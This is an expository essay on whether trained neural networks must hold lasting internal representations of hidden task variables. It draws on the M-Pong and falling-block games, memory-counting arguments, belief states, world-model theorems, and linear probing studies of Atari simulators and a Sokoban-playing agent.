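# Do learning systems need persistent internal representations of task variables?

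## What is being asked: units, activity patterns and task variables

Artificial neural networks learn their behaviour from examples or rewards, and nobody specifies the steps by which a trained network turns inputs into actions. Some of these networks behave as if they kept track of things absent from their current input. A common explanation is that they have formed internal representations, which are roughly things inside a system that stand for things outside it. Philosophers, neuroscientists and computer scientists have long disagreed about how much this explains. Experiments can address the narrower question of whether a network must hold a quantity internally in a lasting form to act correctly on it.

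In *Recurrent neural networks with explicit representation of dynamic latent variables*, Rajalingham, Piccato and Jazayeri (2022) gave humans, monkeys and several hundred small neural networks a simple video game, which they called M-Pong, for mental Pong. A ball crosses a frame, bouncing off the top and bottom walls, and the player slides a paddle up and down the far edge to meet it. Part of the way across, the ball passes behind a large panel and stays hidden until it reaches the far edge. The humans and monkeys saw the ball for about 1.2 seconds before it was hidden for about 0.9 seconds.

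*The evolution of representation in simple cognitive networks* (Marstaller, Hintze and Adami, 2012) uses a closely related game with falling blocks. A simulated agent sits on the bottom row of a 20-by-20 grid, with four upward-looking sensors and a blind spot two cells wide in the middle. Blocks fall diagonally, one at a time, and the agent must catch those that are two cells wide and avoid those that are four cells wide. Only three of the eight possible sensor readings are enough to identify which kind of block is overhead. For the other five, the agent also needs information from earlier in the fall.

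### Units, patterns and the hidden ball

A network that plays M-Pong consists of units, artificial neurons that each output one number at a time. An activity pattern is the outputs of many units taken together, at one moment or over a stretch of time. A pattern can carry information that no single unit carries. Suppose two units can each be on or off, and that they end up in the same state after a large block and in opposite states after a small one. If each unit is on half the time in both cases, watching either one alone reveals nothing about the block's size, but watching both reveals it with certainty. *Information Fragmentation, Encryption and Information Flow in Complex Biological Networks* (2021) reports that agents in a block-catching game of this kind need very little localised information to play it.

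While the ball is behind the panel, the frame looks the same whatever the ball did earlier, so a network that responded only to its current input would move the paddle the same way on every trial. The M-Pong networks are recurrent, which means their activity at one step feeds into the next and can retain information from earlier frames.

A task variable is a quantity that the right action depends on, such as the height of the ball or the width of a block. A context is a condition that changes the right action for the same input. The phase of the game is a context, because an empty frame before the ball's launch requires no movement, while an identical empty frame with the ball behind the panel may require a fast one. A rule would also be a context if the player sometimes had to meet the ball and sometimes had to dodge it.

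An M-Pong player could work out where the ball will arrive without tracking it, because the ball's position and velocity at the start determine the rest of its path. Suppose the frame has height H, and the ball vanishes at height y with vertical velocity v and time T left. Without walls, it would end up at y + vT. With walls, it bounces, and its final height depends on u, the remainder when y + vT is divided by 2H. The ball arrives at height u if u is no greater than H, and at 2H − u otherwise. In a frame 10 units high, a ball that vanishes at height 4, climbing 3 units a second with 4 seconds to go, gives a remainder of 16 and arrives at height 4. A network could do an equivalent calculation once, as the ball vanishes, and hold the answer without ever following the ball. Rajalingham and colleagues call moment-by-moment tracking a "plausible, but not necessary" strategy, and the networks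 they trained on the final paddle position alone did learn to play.

### Looking inside

Different strategies can produce correct play, so researchers have to examine the network's activity to tell which one it uses. In probing, they train a simple model, the probe, to predict a task variable from that activity. For M-Pong, Rajalingham and colleagues used a linear probe, which can only compute a weighted sum of the units' outputs, and measured how far its predictions fell from the ball's true position behind the panel.

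Ablation means silencing or disturbing units and measuring the effect on behaviour. In *Identifying Information-Transfer Nodes in a Recurrent Neural Network Reveals Dynamic Representations*, for example, Hintze, Najam and Schossau (2025) set groups of units to zero in networks that had to report a block's size, brightness and direction after a delay.

Dynamical analysis studies how a network moves through the space of possible activity patterns and where that motion leads. *The Forward-Backward Disconnect* (2026) describes a procedure that searches for fixed points, which are patterns that the network's update leaves unchanged, and then determines whether a small push away from each one dies out or grows. A fixed point is an attractor if every small push away from it dies out.

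### Three senses of "persistent"

"Persistent" can mean staying the same over time within a trial, across contexts, or across further learning. It can also apply either to a unit's output or to its code, the rule that links values of the variable to outputs. A falling block's width does not change, so a unit that encodes it could hold one value. The hidden ball keeps moving, so a unit that encodes its height has to change its output, but the code can stay the same.

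A network can have one sort of persistence without the others. If unit 7 encodes the ball's height from the time the ball disappears until it arrives whenever the rule is to meet it, and unit 12 does so whenever the rule is to dodge it, the code persists within a trial but not across contexts. In a relay, unit 1 would encode the height for the first tenth of a second, unit 2 for the next tenth, and so on. If the order is the same under both rules, the code persists across contexts but not within a trial. Something like this relay occurred when Hintze and colleagues trained plain recurrent networks to answer after one fixed delay. Information about the remembered items moved from unit to unit during the delay.

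Whether a code persists across further learning is a separate question. After training on a second game, the relay network may play M-Pong as well as before but with its units in a new order, so a probe fitted before the extra training fails after it. If a network instead has a different relay for each rule, and both relays stay unchanged through the extra training, its code persists across learning but in neither of the other senses.

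The literature does not always specify which sense of "persistent" applies. In *Transforming task representations to perform novel tasks* (2020), a "persistent" representation is one that the model stores for each task and updates slowly over training, and that it can blend with a new one built from examples. The term here refers to persistence across learning, not to activity within a trial. Persistence across contexts comes in degrees. *Improving the validity of neuroimaging decoding tests* describes a continuum from complete invariance, where the activity that encodes a property does not depend on context, to complete context-specificity, where it changes entirely with context.

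### Carried, used, fixed in form

People often confuse three claims about the hidden ball: that the network carries information about the ball's position, that it uses this information, and that it holds the information in one fixed form.

Whether activity carries information about a feature is a statistical question. Pohl, Walker and colleagues (2026), in *Clarifying the conceptual dimensions of representation in neuroscience*, call this property sensitivity and define it as I(s;r)/H(s), where s is the feature, r is the activity, H(s) is the uncertainty about the feature, and I(s;r) is the part of that uncertainty the activity removes. The ratio runs from 0 to 1. This standard is easy to meet. Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026) point out in *Use and usability* that, by this standard, a person's heart rate represents their excitement.

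Marstaller and colleagues ask for more. They count only what the internal states M add about the environment E once the sensor readings S are given:

R = I(E : M | S)

Suppose that small and large blocks are equally likely and that the current reading fits both equally well. A unit that reliably indicates the block's size then scores one bit, while a unit that only copies a sensor scores zero. A digital camera, which the definition is meant to exclude, also scores zero.

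Even a good score can mislead if the analysis leaves out a relevant feature. Pohl and colleagues give the example of apples whose redness correlates with ripeness. Activity that tracks colour will look like a code for ripeness until someone tests ripe green apples. Similarly, the ball's horizontal position in M-Pong correlates closely with elapsed time, so a probe could predict that position rather well from a network that only counted steps.

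Information can also be present in a form that is hard to extract. Baker and colleagues cite the retina, whose output contains an object's identity but needs much further processing before a simple readout could extract it. The two units that match for large blocks and differ for small ones are a simpler example. Their outputs together carry the block's size, but a linear probe would fail to detect it because no weighted sum of the outputs separates the sizes.

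Whether a system uses an activity pattern is a causal question. Pohl and colleagues call such use functionality. They describe how activity in a brain area might correlate with a feature only because it spills over from neighbouring areas, while the area plays no part in processing that feature. A probe would decode the feature from the area, but silencing the area would not change behaviour.

Fixity of form is closest to what Pohl and colleagues call invariance. To measure it, we hold the ball's position constant and find how much of the remaining variation in activity depends on other things, such as the rule in force. If none of it does, invariance is complete. The answer can reverse depending on what we take to be the vehicle, the physical thing that carries the content. Mace, in *Vehicle Indeterminacy in Memory Neuroscience*, complains that neuroscientists often define their vehicles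 only loosely, as neurons, spikes or some kind of pattern. Rajalingham, Sohn and Jazayeri (2025), in *Dynamic tracking of objects in the macaque dorsomedial frontal cortex*, recorded 1,889 neurons in monkeys playing mental Pong. Single neurons behaved in complex and varied ways, yet a linear readout of the whole population followed the ball about equally well in view and out of it. The population as a whole therefore had a fairly stable code, even without a steady "ball neuron".

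A network must carry information to use it or to hold it in a fixed form, but it can do either without the other. The network that switches between unit 7 and unit 12 uses the ball's height but has no single unit for it. Another network could hold a perfectly steady copy of the height but never use it, because the copy doesn't feed into anything else.

### Two expectations

Many researchers expect that a system needs an internal stand-in for a hidden object to behave competently towards it. In *Capturing the objects of vision with neural networks*, Peters and Kriegeskorte (2021) write, "Out of sight, for a mature primate, is not out of mind." On their account, a viewer continues to represent an object that matters to them while it is invisible, and may even simulate its motion. Eye movements provide some evidence for this. When an experimenter briefly blanks a moving target, the eye keeps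 moving, which researchers cited in *Adaptive Internal Models* (2019) take as a sign that the brain has a model of the target's motion. Marstaller and colleagues argue that we should expect adaptation to produce representation, and in their simulations R, their measure of representation, rose as the agents evolved. The theorems of *What Capable Agents Must Know* (2026) also give some support to this view for agents that must do well across a mixture of tasks.

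The opposing expectation is that competence requires only suitable dynamics coupled to the world. *The Dynamics of Active Categorical Perception in an Evolved Model Agent* (Beer, 2003) analysed a simulated agent that caught falling circles and avoided falling diamonds, scoring 97 per cent on 10,000 random trials. The agent scanned back and forth under each object as it fell. Its behaviour was sensitive to the object's width, but Beer found no circle detector, no corner detector and no combination of activity in its five middle units that stood in for the width. Beer grants that such an agent needs internal state for its past to affect how it responds to the present. But physical systems in general have internal state, and few people would call all of it representation.

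Research on catching offers a human parallel. A baseball outfielder can reach a fly ball by running so that the ball appears to move either at constant speed or in a straight line. *Embodied Cognition is Not What you Think it is* stresses that neither method requires predicting where the ball will land.

These cases have an obvious gap, because the outfielder can see the ball and Beer's agent always had the object in view. Beer concedes some truth to the criticism that this made the task too easy. If the ball is out of sight, the outfielder's rules have no input. The evidence from catching is also ambiguous. *Computational elements of natural vision* describes a model catcher that maintains uncertain beliefs about the ball's position, and its running satisfies all the outfielder rules even though it never measures or represents the angles in them. An observer could not tell from the running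 alone whether a catcher was following the rules or acting on beliefs about the ball's position.

When a ball is behind a panel, both sides can accept that something must persist inside the player. They disagree about whether it has to correspond to the ball, moment by moment, in a way that a researcher could identify.

### Why the games are small

Small games make this disagreement testable. Hintze and colleagues gave their networks 12 recurrent units, which makes 4,096 possible groups, and trained 20 networks for each condition. A researcher can record every unit in such a network at every step, silence any group of them, and rerun the same trial. The simulator also supplies the true value of each task variable, including the position of a ball that no player can see. *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis* (2025) applies this approach in a larger simulated world, logging the agent's internal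 state, its decisions and its surroundings at each step. Nobody can do this with an animal, and even 1,889 neurons are a small sample of a monkey's brain.

Beer compares such agents to Galileo's frictionless planes, which expose a principle by leaving out most complications, and admits that many details of the analysis will depend on how the experimenter happened to build the model. The choice of variables is one such decision. Marstaller and colleagues reduced the 1,600 possible states of their falling-block world to four binary variables: whether any sensor is active, which side the block is on, how wide it is and which way it is moving. They acknowledge that the list reflects their own view of what matters in the game. An agent that relied on some other feature could score low on all four and still catch its blocks.

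## What a task forces a network to remember

An experimenter may look for the wrong variables, but the game sets a lower limit on how much a player has to remember. We can find that limit without looking inside the player.

### Counting states

In a hypothetical task, a block falls down a screen eight columns wide, vanishes partway and later lands in one of the columns. The paddle is one column wide and stays frozen until a signal comes at the last moment, when it jumps to whichever column the network selects. The screen is blank from the time the block vanishes until the signal.

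Suppose that a network with no randomness catches every block. Its future behavior depends only on its present internal state and the inputs still to come. Consider two trials, one in which the block will land in column 3 and another in which it will land in column 6, with identical inputs after the block has gone. If the network were in the same state at that point in both trials, it would choose the same column both times and miss at least one block. The two states must therefore differ.

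This holds for any two columns, so the network needs at least eight distinguishable states, or log₂ 8 = 3 bits. Three on/off units have exactly eight joint states. Because each state leads to one choice of column, a network with only two such units has four states and can cover at most four of the eight columns. A single unit with a graded output could replace the three if the rest of the network could distinguish eight levels of that output.

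In general, two histories belong to the same class if the same actions would be right after either of them, whatever comes next. A task with N classes needs at least N distinguishable states, or log₂ N bits. There can be fewer classes than histories. For example, if the block can vanish in any column while drifting left or right, and re-enters on the opposite side when it leaves the screen, there are 16 histories but only eight landing columns, so the network can remember the landing column and forget which way the block was drifting.

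A more forgiving task requires less memory. If the paddle is three columns wide, positions centred on columns 2, 5 and 7 cover the whole screen, so three states (about 1.6 bits) are enough. Fewer than three are not enough, because no position covers more than one of columns 1, 4 and 7.

### Agents that make mistakes

Real networks miss some blocks, so the argument must allow for error. In *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?*, Yamin, Deka and colleagues (2026) prove a version that does, for an agent that faces one of two conditions without being told which. The agent reaches the same visible state under both conditions, but no action there is good under both. If it chooses wrongly with probability at most η₁ under one condition and η₂ under the other, the distributions of its memory states under the two conditions must be at least 1 − η₁ − η₂ apart in total variation distance, which is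 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that never overlap. For an agent that errs a tenth of the time under each condition, the distance must be at least 0.8.

The theorem derives these error rates from how far the agent falls short of the best possible reward:

η = ε / (ρ γᵗ Δ)

Here ε is the shortfall, ρ is the minimum chance of reaching the critical state, γᵗ is the discount on rewards t steps away, and Δ is the loss from a wrong action there. The guarantee weakens if the critical state is rare or distant, or if mistakes there lose little, so an agent can do well overall and still forget something that seldom matters.

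*What Capable Agents Must Know* quantifies how much forgetting hurts an agent's performance. Suppose an agent has to bet on whether an event will happen. The event has a 90 per cent chance after one history and a 10 per cent chance after another. If both histories leave the agent in the same memory state, it wins half its bets on average, however it bets. With separate states it could have won 90 per cent, so it loses about 44 per cent of the wins it could have had.

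Yamin and colleagues tested their theorem in a small grid world called ForkWorld. A corridor leads to a fork, and the agent can see whether its goal is in the upper or the lower arm. But in half the cases the "up" and "down" actions are swapped, and the agent can discover this only by trying one. An agent without memory reached its goal 19 per cent of the time, compared with the 50 per cent it would have scored by picking an arm at random, because it often failed to settle on an arm. Two kinds of recurrent network scored 75 and 78 per cent, and a non-recurrent network that received its last few observations and actions as input scored 88 per cent.

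Memory clearly helped, but the remaining failures are hard to attribute to forgetting. A recurrent network that was given information about the swap also scored only 78 per cent, which suggests that recurrent networks were harder to train. The agents' internal activity gives clearer evidence of memory. On an agent's first arrival at the fork, a probe could not decode from its activity whether the actions were swapped. On later visits, the probe's accuracy was at least 97 per cent for the agents with memory and 50 per cent for the one without.

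### Belief states

In the block game the player gets a clear view before it has to remember anything. Often the evidence is ambiguous and arrives in pieces. The standard way to summarise it is a belief state, a probability distribution over the hidden states of the world given everything observed so far. Bayes' rule gives the update:

b′(s′) ∝ P(o | s′) Σₛ P(s′ | s, a) b(s)

The sum updates the old beliefs b for how the world may have changed after action a. The first factor then weights each possible new state s′ by how likely the new observation o would be in that state, and the results are rescaled to add up to 1.

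Suppose the player never sees the block, so each column starts with a probability of 0.125. A lamp then flashes on the left or the right, and each flash independently indicates the correct half of the screen 80 per cent of the time. After one flash on the left, each left-hand column has a probability of 0.2 and each right-hand column 0.05. A second flash on the left changes these to about 0.235 and 0.015. If the second flash is on the right instead, every column returns to 0.125.

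A belief state is a sufficient summary of the past because two histories that produce the same belief state give the same odds for everything that could happen next. The agent can therefore discard the history and keep only the belief. Peters and Kriegeskorte note that recurrent networks can implement belief updating, which engineers call a Bayes filter.

A memory that is sufficient for a task often holds much more than the task requires. In the lamp game, the eight probabilities can all be computed from one number, the count of left flashes minus the count of right ones. After ten flashes, this number has only 11 possible values, although the flashes can form 1,024 different sequences. If the player only has to name the likelier half, it can discard the number once the lamp has stopped and keep one bit recording which side is ahead.

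An agent also doesn't always need to remember how confident it should be. *What Capable Agents Must Know* points out that the best bet on an event is the same whether its probability is 60 or 90 per cent. The difference matters only if the task makes the best choice depend on it, for example by letting the agent choose a lottery with a 75 per cent chance of winning instead of the bet.

*Computational Foundations of Cognitive Neuroscience* describes work in which Hennig and colleagues (2023) trained a recurrent network to predict a reward that came at a variable delay after a smell, or sometimes not at all. The network's activity behaved much like a belief state, and a linear readout could approximately recover the true belief state from it. But the activity had fewer dimensions than the belief state and retained only what the network needed to predict reward.

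Sometimes randomness can replace memory altogether. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) gives the example of two places that look identical but need different actions on the way to a goal. An agent without memory that always responds to the same view in the same way never reaches the goal, but one that picks its actions at random eventually does. Random choice works here only because the agent has unlimited time to keep trying. In the block game, the agent gets one attempt, and a random choice of column succeeds one time in eight.

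### Storage in the body or the world

The counting argument requires a difference somewhere in the agent, which includes the paddle as well as the network. When the paddle was frozen, that difference had to be in the network. Suppose instead that the paddle starts in column 1 and can move one column per step as soon as the block vanishes. The network then has to remember only how many moves remain. At first there are eight possibilities, from zero to seven. After four steps there are four, because the paddle has either arrived or has up to three moves left. After seven steps there is only one, so the network can be in the same state on every trial, and the three bits are in the paddle's position.

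Late in the trial, a researcher who examined only the network would find no trace of the landing column, even though the agent would catch every block. To study internal memory, an experimenter therefore has to stop the agent from using the paddle's position as memory, either by freezing the paddle or making early movement useless.

Whether such an agent "remembers" the column depends partly on where we draw the boundary between the agent and its environment. In *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025) allow the environment's state to include the agent's own position. They prove that whenever an agent keeps things within a desired range, an observer can interpret its internal states as beliefs about its environment that change consistently with what it senses. But these beliefs may be trivial, and they belong to the observer's interpretation as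 much as to the agent. For example, once the paddle has arrived, an observer could interpret it as believing that the block will land wherever the paddle is. This belief is true in all eight cases and needs only one internal state.

### Any code will do

Even if the memory has to be inside the network, the argument determines only the number of distinguishable states, not which units carry them or whether the code stays the same from one step to the next.

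Consider two units that store a value v, which is +1 for "go right" and −1 for "go left". At step 0 the first unit outputs v and the second outputs 0. At every later step the network rotates this pair of outputs by 15 degrees, so that after t steps they are:

x₁ = v cos(15°t), x₂ = v sin(15°t)

A fixed readout that is correct at step 0 reads only unit 1. A timed readout changes its weights with the step t and computes x₁ cos(15°t) + x₂ sin(15°t), which always equals the stored value v because cos² + sin² = 1. For v = +1, the results are as follows.

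| Step | Unit 1 (fixed readout) | Unit 2 | Timed readout |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.87 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.87 | 1 |
| 6 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 12 | −1 | 0 | 1 |

After a quarter turn, at step 6, the fixed readout gives zero whichever value the network stored. At step 12, it gives the opposite of the stored value. The network still stores the value, and anyone who knows the step can recover it perfectly.

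If the signal to act always comes at step 6, the network needs no clock, because its output can use unit 2. Unpredictable delays make the task harder. Murray and colleagues (2017), in a passage that *Computational Foundations of Cognitive Neuroscience* reproduces, point out that a purely changing code needs different readout weights at different times, so whatever reads the code would have to measure elapsed time.

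With the rotating code, a stored +1 at step 12 produces the same outputs as a stored −1 at step 0. If the signal can come at either step, the network could be in the same state with the same input when opposite actions are right. The network must prevent this. The obvious way is to stop the rotation, but it could instead add units that keep time. The combined states would then differ, and a single nonlinear readout could use the clock to undo the rotation. So even an unpredictable delay does not require a steady code, although it makes one more convenient.

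The code can also differ between contexts with different rules, as long as something in the network's state or input indicates which rule is in force. *What Capable Agents Must Know* proves that two agents' memories must match, up to a one-to-one relabelling of states, if both agents make vanishingly few errors on the same tests and neither stores any distinction that the tests don't require. The theorem doesn't require the agents to use similar units or similar patterns.

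### Must a general agent contain a model of its world?

Some recent theorems seem to require more structure than this. The best known is in *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025). The paper defines a world model as an estimate of the environment's transition probabilities, the chances that a given action in a given state leads to each possible next state.

They assume an environment with finitely many states, each reachable from every other, and constant transition probabilities. The agent can fully observe the current state. It is instructed to pursue a goal, which can be a sequence of up to n subgoals or a choice between such sequences. For every such goal, the agent's chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best achievable chance.

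The proof recovers a probability from the agent's choices. For example, a sticky door might open on 70 per cent of pushes. With its first action, the agent must commit to the door opening either at most k times in ten pushes or more than k times. It must then make the pushes. "More than k" is the better choice for k up to 6, and "at most k" is better from k = 7 upwards. A researcher who sees the agent switch at 7 can estimate the probability as 7/10 without watching the door.

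Richens and colleagues prove that such questions recover every transition probability P with an error of at most:

√[2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))]

For the door and an agent with δ = 0.1, the error is at most 0.22 if the agent can handle goals with 11 subgoals, and 0.07 if it can handle 101. The result requires the agent to plan ahead. If an agent cares only about the immediate outcome of its next action, its choices provably need not reveal anything about the probabilities.

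The competence assumption is hard to meet. Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *World Models in Pieces*, prove that a suboptimal deterministic agent that ignores the past cannot meet any fixed standard of this kind at every goal depth. They instead certify an agent's model one transition at a time, using only goals that isolate that transition. In practice, the recovery method may also work despite failures. When Richens and colleagues tested it on agents in a random 20-state environment, it recovered the probabilities with a low average error even though the agents failed completely at some goals.

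A bigger limitation for the hidden ball is that the agent in this theorem sees the whole state, so it has no hidden variable to track. The theorem recovers how the world changes, not where anything is at the moment. An M-Pong network could have learned perfectly how balls bounce and still lose track of the hidden ball.

Cifuentes extends the theorem to agents that see only part of the state and may act at random, but this doesn't close the gap, because the extended theorem holds even for an agent that sees nothing. Such an agent can wander at random until it has pushed the door ten times, so only its first decision matters. It needs to know how sticky the door is to make that decision, but it never needs to know its own location. Cifuentes notes that the result could fail under a time limit, and that a blind agent would need no knowledge of the world if its goals concerned only what it observes.

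Goyal and Yadav's *Goal-Optimal Agents Necessarily Learn Predictive World Models in POMDPs with episodic resets* comes closer to the case of the hidden ball. It concerns POMDPs, decision problems in which the agent sees only part of the state, and shows that if the environment restarts between episodes, an agent that is optimal on a rich enough set of goals must encode a model of how its observations will unfold. Predicting what will appear next may well require memory of the ball, but the counting argument already implied that some memory was necessary, without specifying its form.

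Recovering a model from behaviour also does not show that the agent stores it in any particular units. An agent could consist only of a long table of goals and first actions. For the door, its entries would be "more than k" up to k = 6 and "at most k" after that. The table does not contain the number 0.7, but a researcher can calculate it from where the entries change. The theorem applies to this agent as much as to one that stores the probability in a single unit and consults it before every decision. Richens and colleagues acknowledge that their proof does not show that an agent uses the model, for planning or anything else.

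In *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment*, Harwood, Faustino and Altair (2026) calculate how much someone who knows nothing about an environment learns from being told which policy is optimal there for a single reward. The answer is the number of states times the base-2 logarithm of the number of actions, so a policy for 10 states and 4 actions carries exactly 20 bits. They make no claim about how an agent must implement those bits.

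Yamin and colleagues prove that if an agent's memory is good enough to predict how well each action would serve a suitable range of test goals, then some decoder can approximately recover the local transition probabilities from that memory. In ForkWorld, a decoder trained on one recurrent network's activity mispredicted the next position at the fork 17 per cent of the time, compared with 46 per cent for always guessing the most common position. But the theorem allows the decoder to be any function of the memory, including one that reads a clock and undoes a rotation.

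## What can be read out of trained networks

A decoder that can compute any function of a network's memory can recover a variable stored in almost any form, so its success is weak evidence about the form. Researchers who want to know the form usually start with a linear probe because it can only compute a weighted sum of the units' outputs. It cannot, for example, work out how much time has passed and use that to decode a stored code that rotates over time. If the probe succeeds, the variable is available in a simple form, at least in the situations where the experimenter recorded the network.

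### Fitting and scoring a linear probe

To build a probe for the height of a ball, an experimenter runs a trained network through many episodes and records the units' outputs, a₁, a₂ and so on, along with the ball's true height at every step. The network's own weights stay fixed. The probe's prediction is

f̂ = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + b

with one weight per unit and a constant b. Ordinary least squares picks the weights that give the smallest sum of squared errors on the recorded steps. Ridge regression adds a penalty, λ times the sum of the squared weights, which keeps the weights small.

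The usual score is R², which compares the probe's squared errors with those of someone who always guesses the average height:

R² = 1 − (probe's squared errors) / (squared errors of guessing the average)

Suppose the true heights in four test frames are 2, 4, 6 and 8, and the probe predicts 3, 4, 6 and 7. Its squared errors add up to 2. Guessing the average, 5, for every frame gives 20, so R² is 1 − 2/20 = 0.9. A probe that does only as well as guessing the average scores 0, and one that does worse has a negative score.

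For a yes/no variable, the probe is usually a logistic regression, which turns the weighted sum into a probability. Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues (2018), in *Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning*, fitted such probes to an agent that played Capture the Flag from the screen image. They tested 200 features, such as whether the agent had the flag. For "both flags are lying away from their bases", the probe scored 91 per cent on a measure where 50 per cent is chance. The same probe on a simpler agent scored 70 per cent. They also found a unit that was active only when a teammate held the flag. This information was spread over many units after 45,000 games and became concentrated in the single unit only at around 200,000 games, so its encoding changed during training even though the information persisted.

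Plain accuracy can make a probe look better than it is if one answer is much more common than the others. Allchin (2026) corrects for this in *When Does Reward Teach State?* by dividing the probe's improvement over always guessing the most common answer by the largest improvement possible. If the most common answer is right half the time and the probe is right 80 per cent of the time, the corrected score is 0.3 / 0.5, or 0.6.

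### Controls

A probe can score well because of the input rather than the network. While a ball is in view, its height is already in the pixels, so the experimenter should fit the same kind of probe to the raw input and compare. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) made this comparison for language models that played games. A linear predictor given only the observable features of the game could easily recover how often an opponent had chosen each action, which is a simple function of the visible history. It could not recover two other variables that depended on the history in nonlinear ways, and for those the models' internal activity did add information. For a recurrent network, a fair comparison requires giving the input probe past frames as well as the current one. Otherwise the probe will fail on every variable that requires memory, however simple.

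A second check is to probe an untrained network, because random connections preserve a surprising amount of information about the input. *Analyzing analytical methods* (2020) describes how a randomly initialised recurrent network turns its input into structured activity, which engineers use by leaving the random network unchanged and training only a readout. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, likewise advises comparing a probe's score with the score random features achieve. In M-Pong, an untrained recurrent network could carry traces of where the ball was a few frames ago without having learned anything about the ball.

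The test data must also come from different episodes than the training data. Neighbouring frames are almost identical, so if frame 100 is in the training set and frame 101 is in the test set, a probe with many weights can do well by memorising. Allchin put each episode entirely in either the training set or the test set.

Even when tested on separate episodes, a probe may succeed by memorising recurring inputs. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019) tests for this by assigning each type of input, such as a word, a random label that a probe can learn only by memorising it. A probe's selectivity is its score on the real task minus its score on this control task. Probes predicted parts of speech about as accurately from one layer of the language model ELMo as from random features, but with much higher selectivity.

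Another risk is that a more flexible probe may compute the variable itself instead of reading it from the network. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes this concern about Othello-GPT, a transformer trained only to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. Nonlinear probes recovered the whole board from its activity, but it was unclear whether the network represented the board or the probes computed it. Later researchers recovered the board with linear probes, but only after they relabelled the squares as "mine" and "yours" instead of black and white. Linear probes can miss information, however. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) cites a nonlinear probe that recovered the syntax of sentences more accurately than comparable linear probes in several languages.

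### Simulators of Pong and Breakout

*What Do World Models Learn in RL?* (Zhang, 2026) applied these methods to IRIS and DIAMOND, two networks that learn to simulate Atari games. Both predict upcoming frames and do not play, so they cannot show what a player needs to represent. IRIS converts each frame into 16 symbols and uses a transformer to predict the symbols that follow, while DIAMOND generates frames by removing noise from an image. Zhang recorded 10,000 frames per game, took the true positions from the console's memory, and fitted both ridge probes and small nonlinear networks.

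In Pong, the ball's position was almost perfectly readable. The best linear probes reached an R² of 0.97 for IRIS and 0.98 for DIAMOND, and nonlinear probes reached about 0.99 for both. Breakout, which has a wall of bricks and a busier picture, gave lower scores for the ball:

| Variable in Breakout | Raw pixels, linear | IRIS, linear | IRIS, nonlinear | DIAMOND, linear | DIAMOND, nonlinear |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
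| Ball, horizontal | −1.31 | 0.85 | 0.91 | 0.81 | 0.91 |
| Ball, vertical | −0.48 | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.57 | 0.63 |
| Paddle | 0.999 | 0.999 | 0.999 | 1.000 | 0.999 |

The paddle row shows why the raw-input control matters. The simulators score 0.999, but the raw pixels give the same score, so it is no evidence that the simulators have done anything with the paddle's position.

Probes predict the ball's position clearly better from the simulators than from the pixels. The pixels do contain the position, since the ball is visible on the screen, but a frame has thousands of pixels, and the lightly penalised probe probably got a negative score because it fitted accidents of its training frames. The simulators make the position easier to extract, which is different from keeping track of a ball that has gone out of sight. In IRIS, most of this improvement happens before the transformer combines frames.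 The single-frame encoder already gives an R² of 0.83 for the ball's horizontal position, and the transformer raises it to only 0.85. Zhang acknowledges that probes of single frames may miss what the transformer encodes about time.

A linear probe can miss information that is present in a network's activity. At one stage of DIAMOND, a linear probe for the ball's horizontal position in Breakout had an R² of −0.27, while a nonlinear probe on the same activity reached 0.91.

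Zhang also pushed IRIS's activity along the directions the probes had found. Larger pushes changed the predicted symbols more, with a correlation of at least 0.96, and Zhang concludes that the network uses these directions. This is weak evidence, because a larger push in almost any direction is likely to have a larger effect. A stronger test would check whether the predicted ball moved to where the push should have put it, and whether a push of the same size in a random direction had a smaller effect.

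### Plans in a Sokoban player

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, ran a test of this stronger kind on a network that does play. In the puzzle game Sokoban, a player pushes four boxes onto four targets in an 8-by-8 grid. The player cannot pull them, so a careless push can make the puzzle unsolvable. The agent was a recurrent network with three layers, each holding 32 numbers for every square of the grid. It had learned from reward alone and had no built-in model of the game.

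Bush and colleagues used probes to predict what would happen later in the episode. For each square, one probe predicted whether the agent would step onto it and, if so, from which direction. Another predicted whether a box would be pushed off it, and which way. The smallest probes used only the 32 numbers for that square. The researchers trained the probes on 3,000 episodes and tested them on 1,000 episodes from other levels. Most squares never hold a box, so they scored the probes with an average that counts rare answers as much as common ones.

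The probes far outperformed others that received the raw board. Adding the eight neighbouring squares to the input hardly helped these probes, although it helped the raw-board probes a great deal. The agent therefore seems to store its plan for each square at that square's position in the network. This layout is partly built in, because the network applies the same connections at every square.

When the researchers drew the decoded directions on the board, the arrows usually formed connected paths from boxes to targets. When they made the agent stand still for its first five steps, the probes predicted its later moves better and better, although the board had not changed. The agent must therefore have carried information over from one step to the next within the episode.

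To test whether the agent acted on these plans, Bush and colleagues built levels with a short route, which the agent normally took, and a long one. They then used the probes' weights to edit the agent's activity, adding the pattern for "never" to squares on the short route and the pattern for the appropriate direction at the start of the long one. An edit counted as a success only if the agent solved the level by the long route. The table gives the success rate for edits to each layer, along with results for random patterns of similar size.

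| Layer edited | Agent's route, probe patterns | Agent's route, random patterns | Box's route, probe patterns | Box's route, random patterns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6 | 33.7 | 56.2 | 31.5 |
| 2 | 90.1 | 29.8 | 72.7 | 30.9 |
| 3 | 98.8 | 27.8 | 80.6 | 4.1 |

The random patterns worked surprisingly often, perhaps because any disturbance on the short route can make the agent avoid it, and their success varied widely from one random draw to the next. The probe patterns still did much better in every layer. But the researchers reapplied the "never" pattern at every step, so the experiment does not show that an altered plan would have lasted on its own.

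*Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024) also found plans in the same type of network, using similar probes. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025) traced these plans to particular channels, where a channel is one of the 32 numbers per square. Many of these channels directly encode a tendency to move in one direction.

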